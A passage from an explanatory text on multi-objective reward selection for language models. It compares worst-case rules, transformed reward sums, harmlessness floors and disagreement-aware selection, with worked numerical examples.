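Son and colleagues blame overoptimisation of the harmlessness reward model. Selecting by harmlessness alone gave the lowest win rates, and a worst-case rule relies on that reward whenever it is the lower of the two. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have contributed. If it gave nearly all of this model's answers high marks for harmlessness, helpfulness would usually be the lower mark, and selecting by helpfulness would raise that lower mark.

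One example in the RMOD paper suggests that the method's advantage doesn't always come from protecting the lower reward. A user asked the model for the ugliest part of its body. Equal weighting produced an answer that scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness, while RMOD's answer scored 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's answer also has the higher sum, so equal weighting would have selected it if choosing between the two finished answers. The difference must have arisen from choices between unfinished answers, where the value function estimates how each will turn out.

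RMOD also beat equal weighting in a test with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, but both methods did worse as the number of values grew. Some decline is unavoidable because the lowest of two independent standardised rewards averages −0.56, while the lowest of ten averages −1.54.

Fine-tuning can avoid most of the computation RMOD needs to answer a prompt. Son and colleagues trained a model on RMOD's answers to 16,000 prompts, and it had a judged win rate of 57.9% while generating only one answer per prompt.

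### Requiring every quality to be good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each reward before adding them up. They call a response good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference response on that quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's reward. If people's judgements of the different qualities of a given response are independent, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The logarithm of the product is a sum:

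$$\sum_g \log \sigma(r_g - r_{g,\text{ref}})$$

Choosing the response with the highest sum therefore chooses the one most likely to be good on every quality.

In one example, the first of two responses has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. The second has a 45% chance on one quality and a 99% chance on the other. The two responses have the same total raw reward, so a plain sum ranks them equally. But the first has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both qualities, compared with about 45% for the second.

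The reference rewards take the place of weights. If we treat the scores of A, B and C as Bradley–Terry rewards and set every reference to 0, B has a 22.5% chance of being good on all three qualities and C has a 21.4% chance. If we lower the reference for helpfulness to −1, C's chance rises to 28.7% and B's to 24.6%, so C is chosen instead. Nearly every candidate is then helpful enough, so the choice depends on the other two qualities. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Raw rewards also have no fixed zero across prompts, and comparing responses with a reference for the same prompt avoids this problem.

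Wang and colleagues tested this transformed sum with best-of-K for K up to 191, using small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set the reference value for each quality to the reference model's median reward. A selected response won if a larger reward model scored it above the median on both qualities. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, even though the researchers had chosen that weighted sum by its results on the same test. With either rule, the best-of-191 responses still reflected a negative correlation between the two rewards in the original model.

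The test measures exactly what the transformed sum is designed to improve, and the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones. The test is good evidence that the transformation produces more balanced responses, but weaker evidence that users would prefer them. The independence assumption can also fail, for example if someone marks an answer as unhelpful because they find it offensive.

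### Floors

To set a floor on harmlessness, a developer has to decide how harmless an answer must be, but not how much helpfulness to give up for a little more harmlessness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) bases this approach on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue one main goal and accept results that are good enough on the others.

They chose a minimum harmlessness reward by sorting a model's responses into six bands by that reward, from −36 to 0, and asking GPT-4 which were harmless. It judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. Selection by helpfulness may still favour the harmful responses that pass, as it did the petrol answers.

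SITAlign applies floors, or minimum values for rewards, as the model generates each token. The method converts these floors into weights, and a reward that already meets its floor gets a weight of zero. Each floor applies to the predicted final reward, averaged over the possible next tokens, so a finished answer can still fall below it. Best-of-K can enforce a floor more strictly by checking each finished candidate.

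In GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness, SITAlign with a floor on harmlessness had a 22.3% higher rate of wins and ties than a method that mixes several models' predictions with fixed weights. The weighted method did better on harmlessness. The comparison shows that accepting less harmlessness can make answers more helpful, but not that a floor works better than a different set of weights. When Chehade and colleagues raised the floor, helpfulness fell, while the gain in harmlessness soon levelled off.

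Sometimes no candidate meets the floors. In the normal example above, about 28% of responses meet floors of 0, the average, on both harmlessness and conciseness. With these floors, 27% of pools of four contain no candidate that meets them, compared with 0.5% of pools of 16. If only 2% of the responses to a prompt meet the floors, 72% of pools of 16 contain none that do.

The developer must decide what the system does when no candidate meets the floors. Suppose the floor for A, B and C is 0.4. All three fail, and a system that falls back on helpfulness alone returns A. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.4 therefore replaces the most balanced answer with the least harmless one. Safer options are to return the candidate that misses the floors by the least (C, by 0.1), draw more candidates or give a stock refusal.

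### Disagreement between raters

Averaging people's ratings can hide a conflict as well. If four people rate one answer 7, 7, 7 and 7 and another 10, 10, 10 and 2, the second has the higher average but leaves one person very unhappy. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, instead choose the answer with the highest value of

$$V = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta R_i}\Big)$$

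where the $R_i$ are the n ratings. As β approaches zero, V approaches the average rating, and as β grows, V approaches the lowest. At β = 0.1 the second answer wins by 7.3 to 7.0, but at β = 1 it loses by 3.4 to 7.0. Zou and colleagues use a similar formula to combine several reward models. Applied to the standardised scores of A, B and C, it returns B at β = 0.5 and C at β = 1, so it offers a range of choices between the equal sum and the worst-case rule.

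One version of DARC finds the candidates whose V is close to the highest and returns the one whose ratings vary least. Zou and colleagues compared it with ordinary best-of-K on the same pools, using raters whose scores were not used in the selection. DARC's answers averaged 8.08, compared with 7.56 for best-of-K, and the standard deviation between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. On the 20% of prompts where raters had disagreed most about the best-of-K answer, DARC won 51 comparisons, tied 45 and lost 4. On the 20% with the least disagreement, 80 of 100 comparisons were ties.

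Another version considers only candidates within a set limit on disagreement. If no candidate meets the limit, it considers the whole pool, so the limit has no effect.

Few developers have several human ratings for every candidate answer, so Zou and colleagues also tried rewriting each answer in several ways and measuring how much a reward model's score changed. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement between human raters. It can miss errors that rewriting doesn't remove. For example, if a reward model overrates lists and every rewrite is still a list, the score will be too high each time but will barely change.

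Disagreement among raters can reveal a loss that doesn't show in the average rating. For example, most people may like an answer that those who care about safety rate poorly.

### What selection can't provide

A selection rule can return a response as helpful as B and as concise as C only if the pool contains one. In the normal example, only 8.4% of responses are above average on all three rewards. The chance that a pool contains at least one such response is 30% with four candidates and 75% with 16, so a larger K is useful when the rule takes all three rewards into account. If the reference model almost never writes a short, safe and helpful answer to some prompt, changing its instructions or training may help more than changing the selection rule.

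Adding rewards to the rule doesn't necessarily protect qualities that nobody measures. Suppose the warmth of an answer has a correlation of −0.3 with each of helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. At K = 16, selecting by helpfulness alone lowers warmth by 0.53 standard deviations. Selecting by the equal sum lowers it by 1.12, because colder answers tend to score higher on all three rewards.
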